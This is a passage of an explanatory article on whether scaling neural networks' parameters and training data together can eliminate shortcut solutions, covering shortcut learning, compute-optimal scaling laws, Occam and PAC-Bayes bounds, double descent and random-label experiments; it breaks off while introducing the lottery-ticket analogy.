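# Whether scaling data and parameters together can eliminate shortcut solutions in neural networks

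## What is a shortcut solution, and what does scaling data and parameters together mean?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data similar to a neural network's training data but fails when conditions change, because it uses a cue that is not part of the intended task. Researchers have found shortcuts in image classifiers, medical software and language models. Developers have improved their networks largely by scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them on more data. Whether doing both together eliminates shortcuts is disputed, and the answer matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress from past trends.

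A neural network is a mathematical function from an input, such as a photograph, to an output, such as the label "cow". Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function; a small network has thousands, and the largest language models have more than a trillion. The developer supplies training examples, each an input with its correct output, and a measure of error, the loss. An algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps so that the loss goes down. For a classifier the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over all *n* examples:

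L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(correct label)

The loss on that photograph is 0.01 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 3.2 if it gives it a probability of 0.04. Language models use the same loss. The label is the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the input is the text before it, so every token of text is a training example.

### Rules that fit the photographs

Suppose a developer wants a network that tells cows from other animals, and collects 1,000 photographs, half of them of cows. Of the 500 cows, 480 stand on grass, while only 20 of the 500 other animals do. The core feature, meaning the property that defines the right answer in every setting, is the animal's shape. But the shortcut "grass means cow" gets 960 photographs right. The other 40 are counterexamples, which are training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

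Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, arranged decision rules in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Some of those rules solve the training data. Fewer also pass an in-distribution test, on new examples from the same source as the training data. Fewer still pass an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, on examples from a different source, and the intended solution is in this smallest set. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the OOD test. The table applies these sets to the cow example, using invented figures and an OOD test of 50 cows on beaches and 50 other animals in meadows.

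| Rule | Training photographs | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "cow" | 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| Memorise the training photographs, guess on the rest | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Grass means cow | 96% | about 96% | 0% |
| Cow shape means cow | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A spurious solution is any function a network can represent that fits the training data and is wrong elsewhere. Memorising and the grass rule are both spurious (the grass rule fits all but 40 photographs). A developer can easily catch a memorising network by testing it on new photographs from the same source, where it will do badly. This failure is called overfitting. The grass rule is harder to catch because it scores 96% on those photographs. If every cow in the source stood on grass and no other animal did, the grass rule and the shape rule would give the same answers on any in-distribution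 test, however large.

Geirhos and colleagues built such a case by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate them, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, which showed that it had learned position. Members of the same team point out in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that nothing in the training data favoured shape; people just expect the network to use it. The network learned position because of its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than another when both fit the data. A convolutional network applies the same filters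 across the whole image, so it could not have used this shortcut.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that such openings do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. This is plausible in the cow example, where 10,000 photographs from the same source would contain about 400 counterexamples instead of 40, still 4% of the total. But their claim is about the cues that data make available. Whether a network uses those cues may depend on its size as well as on the data.

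### Too many parameters, or too few

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set perfectly, even with random labels, which follow no pattern and can only be memorised. An overparameterised network could use grass for 960 of the cow photographs, memorise the 40 counterexamples, and reach a training loss as low as that of a network that had learned shape. Overparameterised networks can still do well on new data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens of text, with up to roughly seven parameters per token. Under the standard training recipe, bigger models overfitted. With much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, the loss on new text kept falling smoothly as the models got bigger. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight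 decay.

Underfitting is the opposite problem: the network is too small or too constrained to capture the pattern in the training data. A network that could register only the average colour of a photograph could not represent a cow's shape, so the grass rule would be the best it could do. Language models also tend to perform worse when they are smaller. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs for ordinary Transformers, the standard design for such models, at four sizes. These include one run at each size with a single pass over 8.5 to 11 billion tokens. In those runs, loss on unseen documents was 2.65 for the model with 27 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), 2.47 at 85 million, 2.33 at 206 million and 2.21 at 680 million. The smallest model had the highest loss even though it was trained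 on slightly more text than any of the others.

### Growing both at once

Joint scaling means increasing the number of parameters and the amount of training data together, usually in a fixed ratio. The best-known ratio comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who asked how to spend a fixed budget of computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with a formula:

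L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every next word. The term with N is the penalty for underfitting, which shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training, which shrinks as the amount of text grows. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when N and D both rise roughly with the square root of that amount. With ten times the computation, the best choice is therefore about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens.

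This rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 21 trillion for a model with one trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every task, including 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

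Developers now typically train models on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the rule recommends. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Their sample spans several years and leaves out developers who do not publish both counts. Developers usually go so far past the rule because a smaller model is cheaper to run for each query, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains, and training on extra text partly makes up for its smaller size.

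Recent releases fit this pattern, but mixture-of-experts models have two ratios to report. These models use only a fraction of their parameters, the active ones, on any given token, so one ratio counts all parameters and the other counts only active ones. The research institute Epoch AI lists models up to July 2025. The 2026 ratios in the table are calculated from the counts in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

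| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 438 | 438 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 113 | 2,460 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 1,220 | 1,220 |

Researchers disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that it falls as compute budgets grow. They estimated 20 to 40 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times beyond their data, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 at that budget. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found a stable ratio when text is measured in bytes instead of tokens.

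The argument that scaling cannot cure shortcuts rests on comparing how many spurious solutions each new parameter adds with how many each new example removes, so it matters how many examples are added per parameter. This ratio also determines whether a language model is overparameterised in the strict sense of being able to fit random labels. Recording a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so 20 random labels take 300 bits, while a parameter in the common 16-bit format holds 16. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter therefore cannot fit random labels, and one trained on several hundred is even further from doing so. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a model with 70 billion parameters may get only a few thousand labelled examples, which leaves millions of parameters for each one. Shortcuts are possible in both situations, since a rule like "grass means cow" takes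 very few parameters to express.

### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law, such as the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. This loss is in-distribution by design, meaning that it is an average over text like the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss, which is a fair estimate of the loss on new text from the same source because their models saw less than one full pass of the corpus. Huang and colleagues used 47,274 documents that they kept out of training and sampled to preserve the training mixture.

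Suppose 4% of the photographs are counterexamples, such as a cow on a beach. A network that relies only on grass and gives a probability of 0.96 to the label the background suggests has an average loss of 0.17. A network that relies on shape and always gives the right label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so minimizing the loss favors shape over the shortcut. If only one photograph in a thousand is a counterexample, the grass network, with its confidence raised to 0.999, has an average loss of 0.008. Its loss on a cow on a beach is 6.9, but its average is lower than the shape network's, so a developer who chose between the two by average loss would wrongly pick the grass network.

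Results for Chinchilla and Gopher show a mild case of the same thing. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on sentences in which a pronoun might or might not refer to a person with a particular occupation. In the "gotcha" items, the right answer goes against gender stereotypes, so these items are counterexamples to a stereotype shortcut. Chinchilla, the model with the lower loss, did better in every group. But for male pronouns, accuracy rose from 76.7% with Gopher to 80.0% with Chinchilla on ordinary items and from 59.2% to 62.5% on gotcha items, so the gap stayed at 17.5 points. For female pronouns, the gap narrowed from 9.1 points to 5.8. Chinchilla has more data than Gopher but fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't test joint scaling. It does show why researchers who study shortcuts like to report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst,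 alongside the average.

Loss is still a reasonable guide to ordinary performance. When Huang and colleagues compared two model designs by loss and by performance on a suite of 109 tasks, the same design did better on both measures in 59 of 71 pairings. But a falling loss curve is not reliable evidence of how a model will perform under conditions that the training data hardly cover.

Forecasters extrapolate such loss curves as well as trends in benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes benchmark scores, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If shortcuts survive joint scaling, an extrapolated loss curve can predict loss exactly on text that resembles the training data and still lead forecasters to overestimate how well future systems will handle new situations. Benchmark trends can mislead in the same way when the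 questions contain the same cues as the training data.

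## How does the argument from counting solutions go?

The argument that scaling cannot cure shortcuts compares how fast extra parameters add spurious solutions with how fast extra training examples remove them. It runs as follows:

1. A network can fit its training data in many ways, and training may end at any of them.
2. More training examples rule out some of the spurious solutions.
3. A network needs more parameters to make use of more examples.
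4. Each extra parameter admits more spurious solutions than the examples that come with it remove.
5. Joint scaling therefore never catches up with the spurious solutions.

An obvious remedy is to add examples without adding parameters. The usual reply is that a network too small for its data underfits.

The argument does not seem to have a standard published version. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, does not include it among the ten points in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, his post on whether larger language models alone could lead to general AI. He comes closer in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, where he writes that more of the functions that fit a training set do badly on new data than do well. But he presents this as a puzzle, because trained networks usually do well on new data. He does not work out how the proportion changes when data and parameters grow together.

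### Fitting the data, and needing more parameters

A comparison with algebra supports the premise that many solutions fit the data. *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* treats each training example as an equation and each parameter as an unknown. If there are more unknowns than equations, and the equations have any solution, they have infinitely many. With a thousand examples and a million parameters, the exact fits would typically form a surface of about 999,000 dimensions, and functions at different points on it can give different outputs on new examples. Because the argument requires more parameters than examples, it describes fine-tuning better than the main training run of a language model, where examples outnumber parameters.

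It is uncontroversial that examples rule out the solutions they contradict. Other factors also narrow the choice of solution, and The Gradient counts data as one of several constraints on what a model can learn.

The premise that more data needs more parameters is about using training computation efficiently. A developer who adds only data still makes progress, with diminishing returns. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, adding tokens to a model of fixed size lowers the loss only to a floor that depends on the number of parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) studies this situation more generally, by fixing either the parameters or the data and letting the other grow without limit. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a camera's aperture and the amount of data to the exposure time. A longer exposure improves the picture even when the aperture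 stays the same, but computation is scarce, and larger models and more data both use it. Many developers already depart from the most efficient balance between the two.

Geometry gives a stronger reason to add parameters. Quanta Magazine (2022) describes a proof that a network needs far more parameters to memorise its data robustly, so that small changes to the input do not cause large changes in the output, than to memorise it at all. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, and passing one smooth curve through all of them takes many extra parameters. This supports the premise that more data needs more parameters, but it is a problem for the rest of the argument, because the extra parameters make better solutions available as well as worse ones.

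### Counting the survivors

The premise that each parameter adds more spurious solutions than its examples remove requires a way to count solutions. Counting parameters is not enough, because a single parameter with unlimited decimal places could encode any finite dataset. But computers store each parameter in a limited number of bits, so a network with N parameters of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible settings, and each setting computes one function.

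Now take a function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of the examples from some source. It gets a randomly drawn example right with probability 1 − e, and gets D independent examples right with probability (1 − e)^D. A function that does so has survived the training data. The expected number of settings that survive even though they are wrong on at least a fraction e of examples cannot be larger than the number of settings times this probability. In logarithms:

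ln(expected survivors) ≤ bN ln 2 + D ln(1 − e)

The first term grows with the number of parameters. The second is negative, and its size grows with the number of examples. If the sum is far below zero, almost certainly no such function fits all the training data, and any function that does fit is then right on a fraction greater than 1 − e of new examples from the same source.

This is the simplest form of the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor. The fewer functions a learner chooses between, the fewer examples it needs. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates a more general version that Blumer and colleagues proved in the 1980s. That version replaces the number of settings with the VC dimension and also covers infinite collections of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the available functions can label in every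 possible way.

As a toy calculation, suppose that each parameter has 16 bits and comes with 20 examples, matching the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of possible settings by 65,536. If a function is wrong on a tenth of examples, the 20 extra examples multiply its chance of survival by 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The bound on the number of survivors therefore grows by a factor of about 8,000 with each added parameter. On a natural logarithmic scale, the parameter adds 11.1 nats to the bound and its examples remove 2.1.

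Functions with a higher e are wrong more often, so they are easier to catch, and the two terms cancel when e is about 0.43. As the network grows at a fixed ratio, the bound shrinks if e is above this value and increases if e is below it. The network's size changes how large the sum is but not its sign. At e = 0.1, the sum is 9 billion nats for a network with one billion parameters and 90 billion nats for one with ten billion.

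This apparent support for the argument is sensitive to the ratio, so the table repeats the calculation for 16-bit parameters at four ratios. The last two, 210 and 1,040, are the medians that Huang and colleagues found for larger and smaller dense language models, respectively.

| Examples per parameter | Nats removed per parameter at e = 0.1 | Net change in the bound per parameter | Break-even e |
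|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +11.0 | 0.99998 |
| 20 | 2.1 | +9.0 | 0.43 |
| 210 | 22.1 | −11.0 | 0.05 |
| 1,040 | 109.6 | −98.5 | 0.01 |

At the ratios that many developers now use, there are more than enough examples to rule out functions that are wrong a tenth of the time. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. All their parameters add possible settings, even those that are inactive on most tokens, so the relevant ratio for Kimi K2 is 15.5 tokens per parameter and its break-even e is 0.51. The break-even also depends on the assumption of 16 bits per parameter. If only four of those bits affected the output, the break-even e at 20 examples per parameter would fall from 0.43 to 0.13.

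If the network's size is fixed, adding examples eventually makes the sum negative for any e above zero. For a network with one billion 16-bit parameters and e = 0.1, the sum reaches zero at about 105 billion examples. At 110 billion, it is half a billion nats below zero. The conclusion that scaling never makes the sum negative therefore depends on keeping the ratio of examples to parameters fixed, and developers choose whether to do that.

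These figures are not estimates for a real language model. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* explains that results of this kind assume the examples are independent draws from one source and their labels contain no noise. Text breaks both assumptions, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other and the same opening can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model will sometimes put its highest probability on the wrong token.

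### An upper bound on bad solutions is not a count of them

The bound can show only that bad solutions are absent. If the sum is 9 billion nats, there may be astronomically many survivors or none. Showing that each parameter adds more spurious solutions than its examples remove would require a lower bound on the number of survivors, which the Occam calculation does not supply.

One reason for the gap is that many parameter settings compute the same function. The formula y = w₁ × w₂ × w₃ × x has three parameters, but it can only multiply x by a constant. One example with a nonzero x fixes that constant, although infinitely many combinations of the three parameters produce it. Multiplying by a fourth parameter would add more settings without adding any new functions.

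In *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, Baldi argues that deep networks share this property. He says the rule that a model should not have more parameters than data points comes from centuries of work with shallow models such as linear regression, and gives mathematical examples in which it fails for deep ones. Parameter settings fall into large classes whose members all compute the same function, so the data only have to determine the right class, not the value of every parameter.

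How much this redundancy reduces the count depends on its source. For instance, swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million parameters, which contribute 11.1 million nats at 16 bits each. Reordering the units accounts for only about 5,900 of those nats. Other redundancies, such as parts of the network that have no effect on the output, may be much larger.

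Skalse doubts that redundancy can solve the problem. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* he points to an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers keep the correct labels on the training images, give the test images random labels, and train a network on both sets. The network can often fit all the labels, so it can represent functions that are right on the whole training set and wrong on most of the test set.

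The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many such functions exist. MNIST has 10,000 test images, each with ten possible labels. If a network could fit every way of labelling them, it could represent at least 10^10,000 functions that agree on the training set, almost all of them spurious. The logarithm of that number is about 23,000 nats. For the number of possible settings of a network with 500,000 16-bit parameters, the logarithm is 5.5 million nats. The true value could lie anywhere between the two, so the upper bound may be too high by a very large factor, but the number of spurious solutions is still enormous.

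Skalse compares a neural network with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a coefficient. Fitting a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points leaves about 450,000 degrees of freedom, and he expects the result to be very inaccurate between the points. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 MNIST images, has about as much freedom but recognises new digits well. Adding parameters typically improves the network further but is likely to make the polynomial worse.

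The Occam bound is the same for both. With 16-bit numbers, the possible settings of each amount to 5.5 million nats, and for e = 0.1 the 50,000 examples remove only about 5,300 nats. If the number of possible bad solutions decided the outcome, both should fail. Skalse attributes the difference to inductive bias, since training favours simple functions among those that fit rather than picking one at random.

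The polynomial in this thought experiment would not inevitably fail. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on training very large networks, mentions that double descent has appeared even with polynomials of degree 1,000. In double descent, error on new data rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. How a polynomial behaves between its data points therefore depends on which exact fit the fitting method selects, and the same is true of networks.

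The same essay agrees that current networks settle on statistical shortcuts, but it attributes them to a shortage of parameters relative to data, together with the usual way of training. It proposes a language model with more than 10 trillion parameters trained on only about 100 million words, which means at least 100,000 parameters for each word. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would repeatedly rise and fall to move the network out of its first solution. In the toy calculation, each word would then have to offset more than a million nats of extra settings. The evidence comes largely from small networks, some of which first memorise a set of arithmetic problems and only much later learn a rule that also solves new ones. The essay calls the proposal speculative and acknowledges that there is essentially no research on training language models of this size. Still,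 the proposal is a coherent alternative that cannot be refuted by counting settings.

### Solutions that are wrong only outside the training distribution

So far we have assumed that e is above zero, meaning that the spurious solution makes mistakes on new examples from the training source. But some shortcuts, like the position rule that Geirhos and colleagues found with stars and moons, are never wrong on examples from that source. Then e = 0, so D ln(1 − e) is also zero, and no amount of data from that source removes the shortcut.

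The table illustrates the difference with three ways of classifying the cow photographs correctly. For each, it gives the number of examples per 16-bit parameter at which the bound breaks even.

| Solution | Share of new photographs from the same source that it gets wrong | Examples per parameter to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise the photographs and guess on the rest | 0.5 | 16 |
| Use grass and memorise the exceptions | 0.04 | about 270 |
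| Use grass, when the source contains no exceptions | 0 | no number is enough |

At 20 examples per parameter, the bound already excludes memorising and guessing, because 20 yes-or-no labels take up 20 bits and a parameter has only 16. The grass rule with memorised exceptions takes more examples to exclude, and the number grows as the exceptions get rarer.

Scaling can drive down in-distribution errors even for a very crude method. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse describes a lookup table that stores all of its training text and assigns equal probability to every continuation of text it has not stored. If the table and the text keep growing together, as parameters and data do in joint scaling, the table will eventually predict new text from the same source as well as any method could, because nearly all of that text will already be stored. The conclusion that joint scaling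 never catches up is therefore false for in-distribution errors in general, although the amount of text required would be absurd. The table would still be useless for text that the source never produces. Skalse makes the same distinction in a reply to a commenter, saying that a system may be very bad at extrapolating to new situations and still reach good in-distribution performance with enough data.

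Skalse also gives an example of a rule that is never wrong in training. Suppose a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only odd ones. He says it will not reliably copy even numbers. All odd binary numbers end in 1, so a network that always puts a 1 at the end makes no mistakes in training. Even a training set of all 2.1 billion odd 32-bit numbers would contain no counterexample to this rule.

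Aaronson and colleagues describe a similar case with pictures of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. A network trained on them might learn to tell cats from dogs, or it might learn a rule that does so when the pixel is red but swaps the two answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly and are easy for a network to represent, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn the strange rule, yet the classical bounds do not exclude it. If 100 pixels were always red, there would be 2^100 such rules, one for each group of those pixels, that swap the answers when an odd number of pixels in the group are yellow, and all of them would agree on every training picture.

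Joint scaling fails to rule out shortcuts of this kind because of what the data leave out. A network of fixed size could keep such a shortcut even with unlimited data from the same source, just as a growing network could. The failure therefore doesn't depend on how fast parameters grow relative to examples, or on the premise about what each parameter adds.

Aaronson and colleagues also extend the Occam bound to test examples that come from a different source than the training examples. Their quantity ρ measures how much rarer a kind of case can be in training than in the test, and the number of examples needed grows by a factor of at least 1/ρ. In the cow example, exceptions to the grass rule make up 4% of the training photographs and all of the OOD test, so ρ is at most 0.04 and the bound requires at least 25 times as many examples. If the training source contains no exceptions, ρ is zero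 and the theorem gives no guarantee. They say that most of the OOD cases that matter in practice are of this kind.

They propose considering only sparse rules, which depend on a few features of the input. With enough examples, every sparse rule that fits the training data will also work on a new source if the training source and the new source have the same distribution over the features that the learned rule and the correct rule use. The sources may differ in every other way. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding irrelevant features barely increases it.

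A preference for sparse rules handles the red pixel example well. Telling cats from dogs takes one feature, if species counts as a feature, while the strange rule also needs the pixel's colour. The preference helps less with the cow example. If grass and shape each count as one feature, "grass means cow" is as sparse as "cow shape means cow". The guarantee also fails once cows appear on beaches, because grass and shape no longer occur together as they did in training. The choice between grass and shape would therefore depend on some other part of the network's inductive bias.

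## Does the number of bad solutions decide which one training finds?

Even if each new parameter adds more spurious solutions than the examples added with it remove, training won't necessarily end at one of them. Training has an inductive bias, so it reaches some functions that fit the data far more often than others. If it were equally likely to reach any of these functions, it would usually end at a spurious one.

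### One network, correct labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on the same photographs with either correct or random labels. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The table shows three networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Every run reached at least 99.8% accuracy on the training images. Guessing would score 10% on the test images.

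| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Each network had the same number of possible settings and the same number of training examples in both runs, so the Occam bound gives the same value for both. A count of possible solutions therefore cannot predict which run will produce a useful classifier. It also doesn't explain why the three networks, which all have between 1.4 and 1.7 million parameters, differ by as much as 33 points in test accuracy when trained with correct labels.

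The networks also had plenty of capacity to memorise the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For these images that is about 102,000 weights, and the Inception network had 16 times as many.

Penalties such as weight decay may shrink the set of available solutions, and they do help, but they are not the main reason for the result. With both weight decay and data augmentation, the Inception network scored 89.05%, about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. When trained on the correct labels without any of the usual penalties, it still classified 59.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 77.8% with all of them.

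The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these scores don't show that the networks learned shapes rather than shortcuts.

### How training chooses among exact fits

For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the features (1, 2) and the answer 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2), but gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, always finds (1, 2) if it starts from (0, 0). Each step changes the weights in proportion to the example's features, so the second weight is always twice the first, and only one pair with that ratio gives the answer 5, regardless of how many other pairs fit. That pair also has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the pairs that fit.

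Zhang and colleagues show that the same thing happens in linear models with more parameters than examples. They also warn that although training selects a solution with a small norm in these models, a small norm does not reliably predict how well that solution will do on new data. When they used this method on the handwritten digits of MNIST, it misclassified 1.2% of the test images. Preprocessing the images reduced the error to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

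Double descent follows from the same kind of selection. Suppose the right answer is the average of two features, and there are two training examples. The first has features 1 and 1 and the correct label, 1. The second has features 1 and 1.01, so its label should be 1.005, but it was recorded as 1.1. A third, irrelevant feature is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. The table shows linear models fitted with more and more features, using the fit with the smallest norm if several are exact. Each model is tested on a new example with features 1, 0.9 and 0, for which the right answer is 0.95.

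| Features used | Weights | Largest training error | Prediction (right answer 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.1 | 0 |
| First | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| First and second | −9, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0.50, 0.50, 0.095 | 0 | 0.95 |

With one feature, the prediction is rough but sensible. With two features, there are as many parameters as examples, and only one pair of weights fits both labels. The examples differ by only 0.01 while their labels differ by 0.1, so the weights have to be large and of opposite sign, and the prediction becomes useless. This is the peak of the double descent curve. With a third feature, infinitely many sets of weights fit both labels exactly, including the bad one with a weight of zero on the new feature. But the fit with the smallest norm uses the third feature to absorb the recording error and leaves the other two weights almost exactly right. For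 a new example with a third feature of 1, the prediction would be off by about 0.1, which is still far better than with two features.

So the number of exact fits went from one to infinity, and the prediction improved. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the same split in a mathematical analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, where the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that absorbs noise. The paper also explains that more parameters can help because a larger collection of functions contains everything in the smaller one, so its simplest exact fit is at least as simple.

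*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that double descent also appears in ResNet-18, a neural network that classifies images, as its layers get wider. Wilson attributes the second descent to flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. As a network grows, flat solutions take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, so training finds them more easily. But it is easy to construct flat solutions that do badly on new data.

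### Weighting solutions instead of counting them

Wilson's general explanation is that a model can be very flexible and still have a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some solutions without ruling any out. His example is a polynomial with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. The model fits a straight line if the points lie on one, and otherwise uses higher powers as needed. On three test problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of training data.

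A theorem that predates deep learning gives this idea a precise form. Before seeing any data, give each function h a prior weight P(h), so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, a function chosen after training on n independent examples satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The penalty in the countable-hypothesis bound depends on P(h), the weight of the function h that training found, not on how many other functions there are. The number of functions matters only if they all have equal weight, because P(h) is then one divided by that number. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this bound from a single function to a probability distribution over functions.

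The weights could instead be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down a list of functions. They never add up to more than 1, however long the list is. The table gives the square-root term for the second function, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Functions in the class | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with halving weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 2^100 | 0.19 | 0.047 |
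| 2^10,000 | 1.86 | 0.047 |

If each function in the list has half the weight of the one before it, the bound for this function stays the same when the class doubles from four functions to eight, or even when the size of the class gains thousands of digits. With equal weights, the penalty grows with the class and eventually exceeds 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate is above 100%. The drawback of unequal weights is a larger penalty for functions far down the list, such as 0.19 for the hundredth.

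For a real network, researchers can compress the trained model and give it a weight that roughly halves with every bit of the compressed file. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this method to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The method also distinguishes the two runs in the random-label experiment. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the penalty about 1.07, so the bound puts no useful limit on the error of a network that memorised them.

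Adding parameters may even strengthen the preference for simple functions. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, although he calls the reason an open question. He also cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until they fit the training data. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way, which suggests much of the preference comes from how many parameter settings compute each function. Suppose 100 settings of a network fit the data, of which 90 compute one good function and the other ten each compute a different bad one. A setting picked at random from those 100 would compute the good function 90% of the time, even though bad functions outnumber good ones ten to one.

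Sterkenburg and colleagues are not convinced that simplicity explains why networks generalise. Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of functions to its performance on new data, but they know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, and almost any function has a short description in some language. They accept that compression bounds can be informative, but only if the functions that fit the data happen to have high prior weight. That depends on the data and does not follow from the theorem behind the bounds.

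This is a fair objection to calling the problem solved, but the counting argument still fails because the bound holds for any weights fixed in advance. It remains unexplained why the inductive biases of neural networks suit photographs and text so well. If they suit the training data only by luck, there is no reason to expect them to suit the data when conditions change. The bound doesn't cover that case because, like the Occam bound, it applies only to new examples from the training source.

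### Extra parameters as ways out of a poor fit

Counting has also misled people who are optimistic about large networks. A popular analogy compares a large network to a pile of lottery tickets. The network contains many small subnetworks, and the more it contains, the more likely one is to start with parameters from which it can learn the task. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) tested this by training networks to imitate a small network with four hidden units.

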